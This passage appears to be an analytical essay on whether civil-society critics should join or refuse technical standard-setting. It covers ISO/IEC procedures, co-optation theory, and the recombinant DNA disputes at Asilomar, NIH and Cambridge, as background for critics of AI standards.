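# Joining or Refusing: Civil Society in Past Technology Standard-Setting and the Choice Facing Critics of AI

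## How technical standards are made and what choices critics have

A technical standard is an agreed document that describes how to make a product, run a process or carry out a test. Standards set the dimensions of shipping containers, for example, and the format in which computers exchange data. Standards for newer technologies also address partly political questions, such as how much risk is acceptable or what a user must consent to. The standards bodies that write them range from formal international institutions to industry consortia and loose groups of engineers. Most standards are voluntary, at least until a law, contract or court relies on them.

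Companies usually supply most of the people who write technical standards. Civil society, meaning organised groups outside government and business, such as consumer, environmental, labour and digital-rights bodies, has a smaller and more awkward role. These groups can join the body that writes the standards, refuse to join, join and later leave, or put pressure on it from outside. They have faced this choice over genetic engineering, nanotechnology, internet protocols and copy protection in web browsers. Groups critical of artificial intelligence (AI) face it now, because standards bodies are writing technical rules for AI too. Whether joining or refusing achieved more in the earlier disputes depends a good deal on how committees write standards and at what stages outsiders can still change them.

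### Who writes and who votes

Standards bodies follow different procedures. The procedure shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is a good one to learn first because it is formal and public. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies. Kerry (2024) points out in *Small yards, big tents* that some are arms of government and others are independent.

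The current rulebook, *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), lets a national body choose its status in each committee. A participating member (P-member) must vote on every formal question and can send experts to the working groups that draft the text. An observing member (O-member) receives the documents, may comment and may attend meetings, but has no vote on the committee's own business. All national bodies, whatever their status, may vote on the two late drafts that go out for ballot.

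An advocacy group can take part in ISO and IEC standard-setting in two ways. It can work through its national standards body, which decides how the country votes and which experts to send. Experts appointed by a P-member (a participating national body) speak in a personal capacity, so a consumer specialist on a working group need not defend a national position. The group can also apply to ISO or IEC for liaison status. Category A, the fuller kind, is open to non-profit legal entities with members worldwide or across a broad region, if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve the application. A category A organisation can attend committee meetings, comment, propose new projects and appoint experts, who may lead projects. Category C gives access to a single working group. Neither category carries a vote, but committees should treat liaison comments in the same way as comments from national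 bodies.

### From proposal to published text

| Stage | Document | Who decides, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | P-members vote, normally over 12 weeks; two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five must promise experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in the working group, by consensus |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment, for eight weeks by default; the chair judges whether consensus exists |
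| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies vote over six weeks, with no further technical changes |

Critics can influence a standard most easily early in the process. The proposal sets the project's scope, and widening it later takes a two-thirds vote. The committee stage is the main occasion for national comments, and the committee must respond to every one. However, the chair may skip this stage if the working group already agrees. At the final ballot, a technical objection can defeat the text but cannot amend it, and the secretariat files the comments for the next revision. A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months lapses unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to a year. A group that wants to follow one text throughout should therefore expect to pay for a specialist's time for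 about three years.

ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leadership decides, case by case, who counts as a concerned interest and whether an objection is sustained. It must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection. If that fails, it may record the objection and carry on, since sustained opposition gives no right of veto. The objector can appeal.

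The formal ballots have firmer thresholds. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 P-members are the only voters, 11 negative votes stop the draft but 10 do not. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments. The requirement for technical comments matters a lot to critics, because the view that nobody should build a technology at all is harder to write up as a technical comment than an objection to a test method.

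### How a voluntary text gains force

ISO standards are voluntary, but governments can adopt them into law, and then the committee's wording binds people who never took part in writing it. In the European Union, the Commission can request a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the related law. The EU's AI Act also uses this arrangement.

Trade law influences national standards less directly. The World Trade Organization (WTO) treats differing national standards as possible barriers to trade and encourages governments to adopt international ones, as Kerry notes. A government whose rules depart from an international standard may have to defend them. In 2002, the WTO sided with Peru against the EU, whose rule on which fish could be sold as sardines was narrower than the international food standard.

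Standards can also gain force through private contracts and lawsuits. A hospital can write a standard into its purchasing terms, an insurer can make it a condition of cover, and a judge in a negligence case can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. This sometimes happens years after publication, when the people who argued over a definition have moved on. Some standards never gain this force because companies don't use them. Careful wording protects nobody in that case, and Kerry considers adoption in the marketplace the main test of a standard's quality.

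### Joining, and the danger in it

The usual terms for the critics' choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. A member who dislikes what an organisation does can leave (exit) or stay and argue (voice). Tufts University's short summary, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, gives two benefits of leaving: the member stops being complicit, and the departure may signal enough dissatisfaction to make the organisation change. Voice is often harder, more stressful and more costly.

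Standards fit Hirschman's scheme imperfectly. A customer can escape a bad shop by leaving, but a privacy group that leaves a committee is still affected by the standard the committee writes for everyone's phones. Hirschman saw the same difficulty with public goods, where a person who quits still bears the consequences.

Later work on exit and voice gives mixed guidance. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reply to Hirschman, argues that leaders respond to unhappy members when leaving is easy or impossible, but less so when it is possible but difficult. In the economic model of *Exit vs Voice*, boycott and divestment are less effective than voice at pushing companies towards responsible behaviour in a competitive world. That result probably doesn't apply well to standards committees, because another investor can buy an objector's shares, but a committee that loses its only consumer group may be unable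 to replace it. The loss also hurts a committee that needs to appear balanced.

The best case for engagement, meaning taking part as a member, observer or invited party, is that the committee will usually finish its text with or without critics, and participants are the ones who propose the wording. Much of a standard's practical effect depends on definitions, default settings and test thresholds, which outsiders rarely see until they are largely settled. Participants see drafts early and can object while changes are still easy to make.

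The main argument against joining is the risk of co-optation. *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, by Holdo and Bengtsson, describes this as absorbing opponents through practices that appear cooperative, so that they work with an institution without gaining any new advantage. The opponents then stop looking independent and lose the credibility that got them invited.

The idea of co-optation goes back to the sociologist Philip Selznick's 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US federal agency for regional development. According to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), Selznick saw co-optation as a pernicious method by which leaders invite others to share power while keeping entrenched power in place and signaling legitimacy. But in his own case, the TVA absorbed the valley's agricultural interests to head off their opposition, and those interests, backed by the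 powerful Farm Bureau, won concessions and altered the agency's original goals. So absorption can also change the institution if the newcomers have power of their own. A small advocacy group with no leverage over the companies involved in setting a standard is in a much weaker position than the Farm Bureau was.

Co-optation can also be slow. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005) describes how the community mediation movement in the United States, which arose in the late 1970s as a local alternative to the courts, was partly absorbed into the court system in four stages over the next quarter-century. If standards work follows a similar course, a group may not recognise when it should leave.

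Through conditional engagement, a group tries to gain access without gradually being co-opted. It sets its terms before it joins, such as publication of all drafts, one requirement it will not trade away, or a date on which it will decide whether to stay. This might work because, as Holdo argues in *Power Games*, cooperation generates legitimacy and co-optation does not, so movements can use cooperation strategically. Hirschman made the related point that voice is stronger when backed by a believable threat of exit. How believable the threat is depends on how much the standards body needs the group. Under the ISO/IEC rules, committees should seek the full backing of their liaison organisations, but they need not treat a refusal as sustained opposition. A consumer body that threatens to withdraw its support from an ISO text is therefore threatening embarrassment, and cannot be sure of causing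 delay.

### Staying out, leaving and pressing from elsewhere

Refusal, publicly declining to take part from the start, makes most sense for a group that opposes the technology itself, because a committee set up to standardise a technology will discuss how to do it well rather than whether to do it. If the group joined, it would spend its time improving something it wants to stop, and its name on the list of participants would suggest that it had come to accept the technology. But a group that refuses gives up early access to the drafts and any say in the wording, and its absence may go unnoticed unless it publicises its reasons.

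Critics can join a standards process and then publicly walk out. A group that has sat through two years of meetings knows who blocked what, and it can tell journalists and legislators about it with more authority than a group that never joined. But it can walk out of each process only once, and by then its participation may already have lent the earlier drafts some credibility.

Critics can also try to change the same rules from outside the standards body, through lawsuits, legislation, local ordinances, campaigns and pressure from customers. The simplest argument for this is that a law binds companies whether or not the standards body agrees. The sociologist Peter Wehling makes a broader argument in *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* (2012), which distinguishes invited participation, in which an official institution asks people to take part on its terms, from uninvited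 participation, which groups start themselves.

The typical format for invited participation is a consensus conference or citizens' jury, where a panel of ordinary people hears experts and writes a report. Wehling argues that such exercises seldom have any political effect. Organisers look for participants without fixed opinions, who are the least likely to have the energy or collective power to follow a matter up. The participants tend to adopt the experts' framing, and the timetable and final report take attention away from the substance. Dialogues with organised groups do somewhat better, but the institution treats each group as the advocate of one narrow interest. An environmental group may warn about risks, but it is seen as overstepping its role if it asks whether the promised benefits are real or whether another technology would serve better.

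Uninvited groups avoid most of these problems. Wehling's main example is associations of patients with rare diseases, which fund small research projects, collect what patients know about an illness and connect researchers who had never heard of one another. They organise, persist for years, learn the science and are open about whose interests they serve. They also choose their own question, which leaves them free to argue that a line of research should stop. Wehling argues that uninvited participation often achieves more for these reasons, and he considers it legitimate because neglected interests otherwise go unheard.

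Wehling's evidence is a set of examples, several of them successes, and he compares uninvited groups mainly with panels of lay citizens, where the contrast is easy to draw. An advocacy group's specialist on a standards committee is closer to the patients Wehling describes than to his lay jurors, because the specialist is organised, informed, openly partisan and present for years. His argument about who sets the question does carry over, since the committee sets the scope and the specialist works inside it. Wehling also warns against making too much of the distinction between invited and uninvited groups, and mentions a 2005 consensus conference on nanotechnology in Madison, Wisconsin, after which some of the participants formed an independent citizens' group. Uninvited groups can also have the same problems as invited ones. It may be unclear whom they speak for, their experts may drift away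 from ordinary members, and companies may fund and use them.

The last option is to write a rival standard and persuade people to use it, which can work if a standard's influence depends on how widely it is adopted. Environmental groups and businesses did this in 1993 when they founded the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber against its own rules. Even ISO and IEC allow competing Technical Specifications, which rank below International Standards, as long as they do not conflict with an existing International Standard. A rival standard can help critics who want a technology done differently, but it offers little to those who want it stopped, and it depends on buyers who care which standard a product meets.

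### Telling whether a strategy worked

A group can win on wording and lose on everything else, so it helps to put four questions to each case separately.

1. Did the text change? Drafts from before and after the critics' intervention are the best evidence.
2. Did anyone use the standard? A strong text that companies ignore counts for little, and so does a weak one.
3. Did binding law change, whether through the standard or around it?
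4. Did the technology arrive later, or under restrictions?

Critics who join mostly try to affect the first of these questions, while those who apply outside pressure mostly try to affect the third and fourth. So people who look only at the text will tend to conclude that joining works, and people who look only at bans will tend to conclude that it doesn't.

Even clear answers to all four questions would not show whether the critics caused the outcome. Suppose a committee is writing a standard for doorbell cameras, and a consumer group joins to press for quick deletion of the recordings. The published standard requires deletion after 30 days, as the group asked. The group had no effect, because the largest manufacturers already delete after 30 days to save on storage and would have written that limit anyway. Now suppose instead that the standard allows 90 days, and the group's members feel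 they wasted two years. Without them, the manufacturers would have set no limit at all, so the group achieved more than in the first case even though it got less of what it wanted.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a group of critics had chosen differently, so the usual evidence is drafts that predate the group's arrival, statements of what companies wanted before anyone objected, and similar bodies where critics chose another course. Participants' own accounts need care, because people who gave years to a committee have reason to remember that it mattered, while people who walked out have reason to remember it as hopeless. Companies may also overstate their critics' influence, because doing so makes the process look fair.

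## Recombinant DNA: the NIH guidelines and the Cambridge ordinance

In the 1970s dispute over recombinant DNA, critics tried most of these options within a few years. They wrote to the scientists who were drafting the safety rules, testified at hearings, sued, lobbied Congress and persuaded a city council to pass its own law. The federal rules and the city's law applied to the same laboratories, which allows a comparison of what critics got from each.

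Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In a typical experiment of the time, a researcher cut a gene out of an animal or a virus, spliced it into a small ring of bacterial DNA and put the ring into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The bacterium then copied the new gene every time it divided. Some biologists worried that altered bacteria would escape from the laboratory carrying genes for a toxin, for antibiotic resistance or for cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until an international meeting could discuss them.

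The safety rules that followed combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, the least restrictive, to P4. A P3 laboratory restricted entry and kept the room, or at least its work cabinets, at low air pressure so that air flowed inward. P4 added air locks, showers, changes of clothing, and treatment of waste and outgoing air. Biological containment, graded EK1 to EK3, meant using bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

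### Asilomar, 1975

The international meeting was held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg drew up the final guest list. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counts about 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries, nearly all of them leading molecular biologists. A few lawyers spoke, and sixteen journalists attended after agreeing not to file stories until the meeting ended. Under the rules, nobody represented an organisation, but the American guests included scientists from Merck and General Electric and nobody from an environmental, consumer or labour group.

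Science for the People was a left-wing scientists' organisation that had grown out of the antiwar protests of the 1960s. Scheffler (2025) notes in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that its Boston chapter had no representative at the meeting, but on the third morning the participants received copies of a letter from its members. In *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues denied that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own, and wanted the moratorium to continue until several proposals for widening public input had taken effect. It would have been hard to dismiss them as ignorant of the science, since they were bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists themselves, and Jonathan Beckwith's team had been the first to isolate a gene.

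The letter made no visible difference, and the conference never formally discussed it. The organisers had set out to decide which precautions each kind of experiment needed, and a request to keep the experiments on hold did not fit that agenda. The scientists reacted more to the lawyers, who described that evening how injured laboratory workers might sue. One lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor could end up with final authority over the rules. Fredrickson thinks their warnings made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning the scientists agreed overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards, and only four or five people voted against the final statement.

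### The federal guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's main funder of biomedical research. The day after Asilomar ended, its new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The organisers had drafted the statement overnight, and the other participants had debated it for a single morning. Most of the committee's members were biomedical researchers too, and by December 1975 they had agreed on full draft guidelines.

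Donald Fredrickson, who had become director of NIH a few months earlier, then insisted on a public hearing. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalls that many people resented the decision, but he thought a hearing was the only way to reduce the tension and prepare for the criticism that was certain to come. Fredrickson had some reason to present the openness as his own idea. But he was also plainly hostile to the more determined critics, whom he accuses of "dangerous overreaction and exploitation", which makes his admission that they had an effect more credible.

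By his account, the hearing of February 1976 changed little of substance. NIH added some administrative structure and turned some of the "shoulds" into "shalls". The final guidelines, released on 23 June 1976, were stricter than the Asilomar statement, according to the summary of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. If the hearing mainly produced administrative changes, the scientists on the committee probably did most of the tightening before it.

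Outside pressure had a clearer effect on the timing of the guidelines, which NIH issued earlier than it otherwise would have. US law requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before taking any action that will significantly affect the environment. In the spring of 1976, NIH knew it might break this law by issuing the guidelines before such a statement. It went ahead anyway, partly because dissidents in several towns were threatening to have the research regulated or banned locally if no federal standards appeared soon.

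The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH money. Two environmental groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, petitioned the government about this gap. They pointed out that only three other agencies had formally adopted the rules, which left a significant part of the research under no mandatory safety procedures. They also complained that the public had lacked an adequate chance to take part in the basic policy decisions. Even Fredrickson conceded the point about coverage. Before the guidelines came out, NIH had urged the White House to coordinate the other agencies, but the president's letters did not go out until September, after two senators had written to him and several cities had held hearings.

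In May 1977 opponents brought two lawsuits. According to Fredrickson, Friends of the Earth, an environmental organisation, wanted the court to stop all recombinant research. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes a narrower demand, that research should wait until NIH had issued a comprehensive environmental impact statement. The two demands were probably close in practice, since such a statement could take years. The other suit, *Mack v. Califano*, sought to block a single NIH experiment meant to measure the risks. The plaintiff lost in March 1978. By then NIH had finished its impact statement, more than 500 pages long with its appendices, and the judge found that the agency had "taken a hard look" at the consequences. The statement, which critics had wanted as a way to slow the research, helped the government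 defend it in court.

Congress did not close the gap either. Members introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, some with heavy penalties. Scientists who had been indifferent began to lobby hard against the bills, and legislators lost interest. Fredrickson also mentions that some of the keenest supporters of legislation wanted a federal law to stop cities from setting stricter standards, while others opposed this just as vehemently. Since no bill passed, federal law left cities free to set their own rules, which mattered in Massachusetts.

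The critics gained most from the revision of the guidelines. NIH badly needed to revise them, because the 1976 text had no amendment procedure and covered many experiments that now looked harmless. The committee started redrafting in January 1977 and defended its proposals at a two-day hearing that December. Most critics who spoke there raised questions of process, although some also attacked particular containment levels. In July 1978 Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, put a further draft out for comment, and his general counsel chaired another hearing on 15 September. NIH received 170 letters. Its staff then held special meetings with a group of environmentalists who wanted to renew some of their earlier demands, and also met drug companies, other agencies and members of the universities' safety committees.

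The new guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. Califano took over the power to appoint the advisory committee from the NIH director and broadened its membership. Fourteen new members joined on 29 December 1978, six of them non-biologists (Congressional Research Service, 1982). According to the National Library of Medicine, Paul Berg and several other scientists protested because they feared that lay members would not understand the issues. Their protest is fairly good evidence that the change was more than cosmetic.

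The same revision loosened containment. It exempted many experiments, lowered the required levels for others and provided for the rules to end once they were no longer needed. In January 1980 NIH again lowered physical containment for some of the experiments that used the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which accounted for roughly 80% of all studies. So the critics gained seats on the committee just as it was removing many of the rules they had hoped it would enforce. Fredrickson acknowledged the bargain, calling the extra procedure a modest burden, offset by "the removal of any grounds for complaint from the most fervent dissident".

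This looks a lot like co-optation, but I would be wrong to call it only that... 

The containment levels came down partly because the evidence had changed. The molecular biologists who wrote the first rules had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the committee, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the research turned out not to pose unique dangers, and that the episode delayed it by two or three years at most. Critics who wanted the work stopped did not succeed, but it is hard to show that the public became less safe.

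The seats also proved useful later. In 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers wanted to abolish the committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson and the committee's new chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, kept it in place while relaxing the rules further. The committee then began reviewing experiments that put new genes into human patients. Fredrickson points out in the memoir that it did so on the public record, whereas the Food and Drug Administration held its reviews behind closed doors. In 1975 Science for the People had asked for public participation before the research went ahead. The public got a limited form of participation almost four years later, and it lasted much longer than the containment rules.

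### Rifkin's lawsuits over field releases

The environmental law that had failed to stop laboratory work was more useful against outdoor experiments. The 1976 guidelines had prohibited the deliberate release of recombinant organisms, but a 1978 revision let the NIH director make exceptions. In 1983 NIH approved a University of California plan to treat potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. The activist Jeremy Rifkin, his Foundation on Economic Trends and others sued, arguing that NIH had not properly studied the environmental effects. In May 1984 a federal judge blocked the experiment and barred NIH from approving any more releases. In February 1985 the appeals court, in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, upheld the block on the California experiment until NIH had made an adequate assessment, but lifted the wider bar.

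Rifkin's suit differed from *Mack v. Califano* mostly in NIH's paperwork. NIH had a long impact statement to show the judge in 1978, but it had written very little about how the frost bacteria might spread. The outdoor tests finally took place in April 1987, about four years after NIH approved them. The suit caused only part of the delay, because the Environmental Protection Agency had begun to require permits and some Californian communities also objected. Rifkin did not win a ban, but his suit set a precedent that an agency approving a field release needed an environmental assessment that could survive in court.

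### Cambridge writes its own rules

In February 1976 Harvard advertised a public meeting in the classified section of a local paper in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about its plan to "renovate" some laboratory space. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, although Harvard intended to build a P3 laboratory for research on it. Several Harvard biologists, including Ruth Hubbard, objected. In June a cover story in a weekly newspaper brought the plan to the attention of the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting Harvard for years over parking, buildings and other matters under the city's control.

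Scheffler, a historian at MIT, thinks the lasting contribution of the Cambridge critics was to turn a question of national research policy into one of local public health. Massachusetts towns had long had broad powers to prevent threats to their residents' health. Once the council treated an escaped bacterium like any other local hazard, it could act without waiting for NIH or Congress. Earlier work by Science for the People had helped make this shift possible. In the spring of 1976 its MIT chapter surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others about safety training, health services and places to eat, and warned that the new laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre.

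The council held hearings on 23 June, the day NIH published its guidelines, and on 7 July. It then voted five to four for a moratorium, but accounts of its terms differ. Scheffler writes that it covered all recombinant work for three months, while Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, gives six months. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written at the time, describes a three-month "good faith" pause that applied only to P3 and P4 experiments. That version is probably right about the scope, because the group complained that research already under way at Harvard and MIT could continue. The group also complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides of the debate.

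The council also appointed a nine-member citizens' review board, none of whom did research in the field. They included a physician, a nurse, a nun, a social worker and Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic sympathetic to Science for the People. For about five months they questioned experts from both sides, a process the local news site Cambridge Day compares to a jury's. The board's report did not take up the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering, which the board considered outside its charge. Its members thought their distance from the laboratories was an advantage because they never worried about losing grants or researchers in their deliberations.

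They recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra conditions, and the council turned their recommendations into law on 7 February 1977. Vellucci first proposed a complete ban. It failed, and Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reports that he then joined the unanimous vote while filing an affidavit to record his opposition. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everybody in the city, whoever paid for their work. It added several requirements of its own:

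- Experiments rated above P3 with EK2 containment could not take place in Cambridge at all, which ruled out P4 work, and every P3 experiment had to use bacteria of at least grade EK2.
- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train all its laboratory staff.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include a technician and at least one community representative with no ties to the institution, whom a city board should approve.
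- Institutions had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to monitor whether bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. Violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure.
- If NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment below that of June 1976, the city's committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge.

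Science for the People had surveyed technicians' training and health a year earlier, and the ordinance made both subjects of enforceable law. The overlap doesn't prove that the survey led to these provisions, though the board was aware of the issue and had a sympathetic member to raise it. Whatever the survey's influence, the ordinance was stricter than the federal guidelines on matters that Asilomar had left to the laboratories.

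Leber argues that historians, journalists and the participants turned the episode into a myth of public participation, and that the council had much less influence than the myth suggests. Harvard's internal quarrel moved into the council chamber, with similar people making similar arguments. Harvard and MIT ran a publicity campaign with Nobel laureates on their side, while the critics were only loosely in touch with one another and had no institution behind them. Harvard never used the new laboratory for P3 experiments. By the time it was finished, NIH had relaxed its guidelines, and the biologist who had asked for it could do his work in an ordinary laboratory.

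The last point is the most damaging, because the ordinance gave the city's committee the job of deciding whether a federal relaxation applied in Cambridge. The critics had won a good ordinance, but Scheffler's history suggests that the committee's role may have counted for little because nobody looked after the rules. In the spring of 1979, a few months after the federal revision took effect, the committee's chair reported that it had lost so many members that it was no longer duly constituted. The city later discovered that an ordinance of 1978 had accidentally repealed the recombinant DNA rules.

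Still, the law restricted some research while it was effective. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to the provost that Cambridge forbade experiments that were legal under the NIH rules. Harvard biologists had to look for lab space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor in New York or further away. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared delays, took important gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory at Porton Down. The city's public health commissioner accepted that local biologists felt handicapped but was unmoved. He thought that if suitably safe organisms did not exist, the rules gave scientists a reason to create them.

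Leber credits Senator Edward Kennedy with putting recombinant DNA on the congressional agenda after the Cambridge controversy, and Fredrickson lists the hearings in Cambridge, Ann Arbor, San Diego and New York among the reasons federal action became urgent. Kennedy's effort produced no statute, but the threat of one was part of the pressure on NIH when it opened its committee.

### Why companies came to prefer local rules

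In 1980 Biogen, a new Swiss-based biotechnology company, was looking for a site for an American laboratory. As a private firm, it was not bound by the NIH guidelines. One of its investors warned against Cambridge because of the local safety committee and suggested neighbouring cities. Biogen told Cambridge officials that the city was "only a preference", but its internal documents, which Scheffler has read, show that its American scientific advisers wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, which more or less required a Cambridge address. Officials in nearby Malden had also raised concerns. A Biogen vice-president concluded that Cambridge was the better choice because the battle there had already "been fought", while the surrounding communities remained uncertain.

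Biogen's enquiry exposed the accidental repeal, and the company negotiated with the city to restore the rules. The council also revived the citizens' review board, dormant since 1977. McKibben (1980) reports in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* that the council asked the board to look at manufacturing. The 1977 rules had dealt with research, which generally used less than ten litres of bacterial culture at a time. A pilot factory needed at least ten times as much and had to dispose of its waste. The board found that many homes and businesses around Biogen's site relied on wooden sewer pipes that were more than a century old and known to leak into basements. A former board member told a hearing that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened".

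Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before it left the building, and accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees. It refused an annual public permit hearing, because the city could then close a plant on which the company had spent millions. The council passed the new ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against. An annual inspection replaced an annual permit review. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*, the most important amendment made firms share the cost of a professional enforcement staff. Councillor Sandra Graham had asked why the city should pay for the profits of private industry.

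Residents therefore got waste treatment, inspections and money for enforcement, though no federal rule required Biogen to offer anything. The company got a procedure it could plan around, and its president said the ordinance held "no surprises". Both sides seem to have got what they cared about most, except for people who did not want the plant at all.

The rules were tested within about a year, when a Biogen technician poured five gallons of recombinant *E. coli* down a sink in June 1982. The company was negotiating a larger plant at the time, and its president took water samples from nearby sewer drains and answered city officials' questions. In a place without rules, such an accident could easily have led to a moratorium.

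The Genetics Institute, founded by another Harvard scientist, learned this by trying two cities that had no ordinance. Late in 1980 it chose a building in Somerville, next to Cambridge. In a letter to the city, the company blamed the old safety fears on left-wing radicals and publicity-seeking politicians, and 200 unconvinced residents came to a meeting. Somerville withheld a permit and seemed ready to consider a complete ban, so the company gave up. It turned to Boston, where it faced an organised neighbourhood that had spent years fighting a diesel power plant. The campaign there led to an ordinance much like Cambridge's, after biomedical researchers had lobbied against a tougher draft. In 1982 the company moved to Cambridge.

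Banks gave companies another reason to like settled rules. Venture investors wanted to pay for scientists rather than buildings, so a young company had to borrow to build a laboratory, which could cost four times as much as an office and was hard to convert to other uses. Lenders were already nervous about firms with no products, and a public protest that delayed construction could also lose them money. They began to check routinely for possible opposition before lending. Long after the controversy had died down, lenders and landlords were asking the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had been through the city's approval process.

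By 1990 the industry itself was promoting local regulation. A report for the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, the companies' trade association, praised Cambridge because firms there trusted that the rules "were set and would not change precipitously". The council offered other towns a model ordinance based on the Cambridge one. In 2009 it began to grade communities from bronze to platinum, and the clearest way to earn platinum was to adopt a Cambridge-style ordinance. Scheffler counts ninety local regulations in the Boston area by 2024.

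Not all ninety rules were victories for the critics. Many of the later ones came from towns that wanted biotechnology jobs and tax revenue, and the trade association's model left approvals to the board of health rather than to public hearings. As the rules spread, the public debate that had produced them shrank. Most activists had left by then. Groups that grew out of Science for the People turned to cloning, genetic screening and other global questions, and Scheffler finds them largely absent when Cambridge was deciding whether to host the companies. No citizens came to object when Biogen applied to expand in 1982. Vellucci changed his mind once he saw the tax revenue, though he still played the adversary in public. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled him saying privately before a public hearing, "I'm going to roast you", but "don't worry I want you here."

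California is the main reason to be careful about generalising from Cambridge. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly to avoid public demands for regulation elsewhere, and the Berkeley company Cetus put its recombinant laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed rules too, Cetus stayed and hoped that nobody would enforce them. Cambridge could insist on conditions because the companies wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. They would probably have left a town that had nothing they needed.

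Massachusetts courts later strengthened the legal basis for the cities' recombinant DNA ordinances. In the 1980s the consulting firm Arthur D. Little sued over a Cambridge ban on certain toxic chemicals that it was studying for the Defense Department. The state's highest court upheld the ban and found that federal law did not override stricter local health rules. The Cambridge committee still exists, and the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) provides that if NIH abolishes its guidelines, the last version will remain in force in the city. A group that wanted durable safety rules gained more from a council majority in 1977 than it could have won at Asilomar, although it needed a company acting in its own interest to save the result.

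### Asilomar again, 2025

In February 2025, fifty years after the Asilomar meeting, a group of historians and bioengineers held a conference at the same site, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology." *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut 2025) argues that the legacy of the 1975 meeting lies more in its approach to scientific self-regulation, which people have since held up as a model, than in any specific rule. Critics of biotechnology object to that legacy, and many of them refused to support the 2025 meeting.

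While the conference was under way, 49 organisations and 41 individuals signed an open statement rejecting it. They called it a "closed-door event of screened participants geared towards those who stand to gain", and wanted governments to regulate biotechnology through bodies with political authority and financial independence. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) adds that several critical scientists had applied to attend but were not admitted. GMWatch campaigns against genetically modified food and signed the statement, so this is one side's account, and the organisers may have turned away many other applicants too. Still, some of the critics would have gone, so the boycott was partly a response to exclusion.

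One critic who did go was Naomi Kosmehl of Save Our Seeds, a group that campaigns on genetically modified crops. She won a grant to attend as one of fifty "Next Generation Leaders" among about 300 participants. In *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*, Kosmehl (2025) found that most participants worked in biotechnology and worried less about safety than about the public's lack of trust in them. Some working groups turned into discussions of how to lobby ministers. One scientist told her, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast". When somebody suggested refusing money from the Pentagon's research agency, people laughed politely, and another participant replied that they would then have no projects left.

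Kosmehl had no apparent effect on the proceedings. By her account, a proposal for graded safety levels for organisms released into the environment started out strongly, but on the last day participants suggested dropping "safety" from its name because the framework should also reflect benefits. She could report that shift because she was in the room, and the 49 organisations outside could not have known about it otherwise. Together, the statement and her report served the groups reasonably well, since they withheld their endorsement and still learned what happened. They also gave up less by staying away than they would have in 1975, when NIH was waiting to turn the scientists' text into rules. Neither GMWatch nor Kosmehl mentions any agency that was ready to do the same in 2025.

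## Genetically modified food: consumer groups inside Codex and refusals outside it

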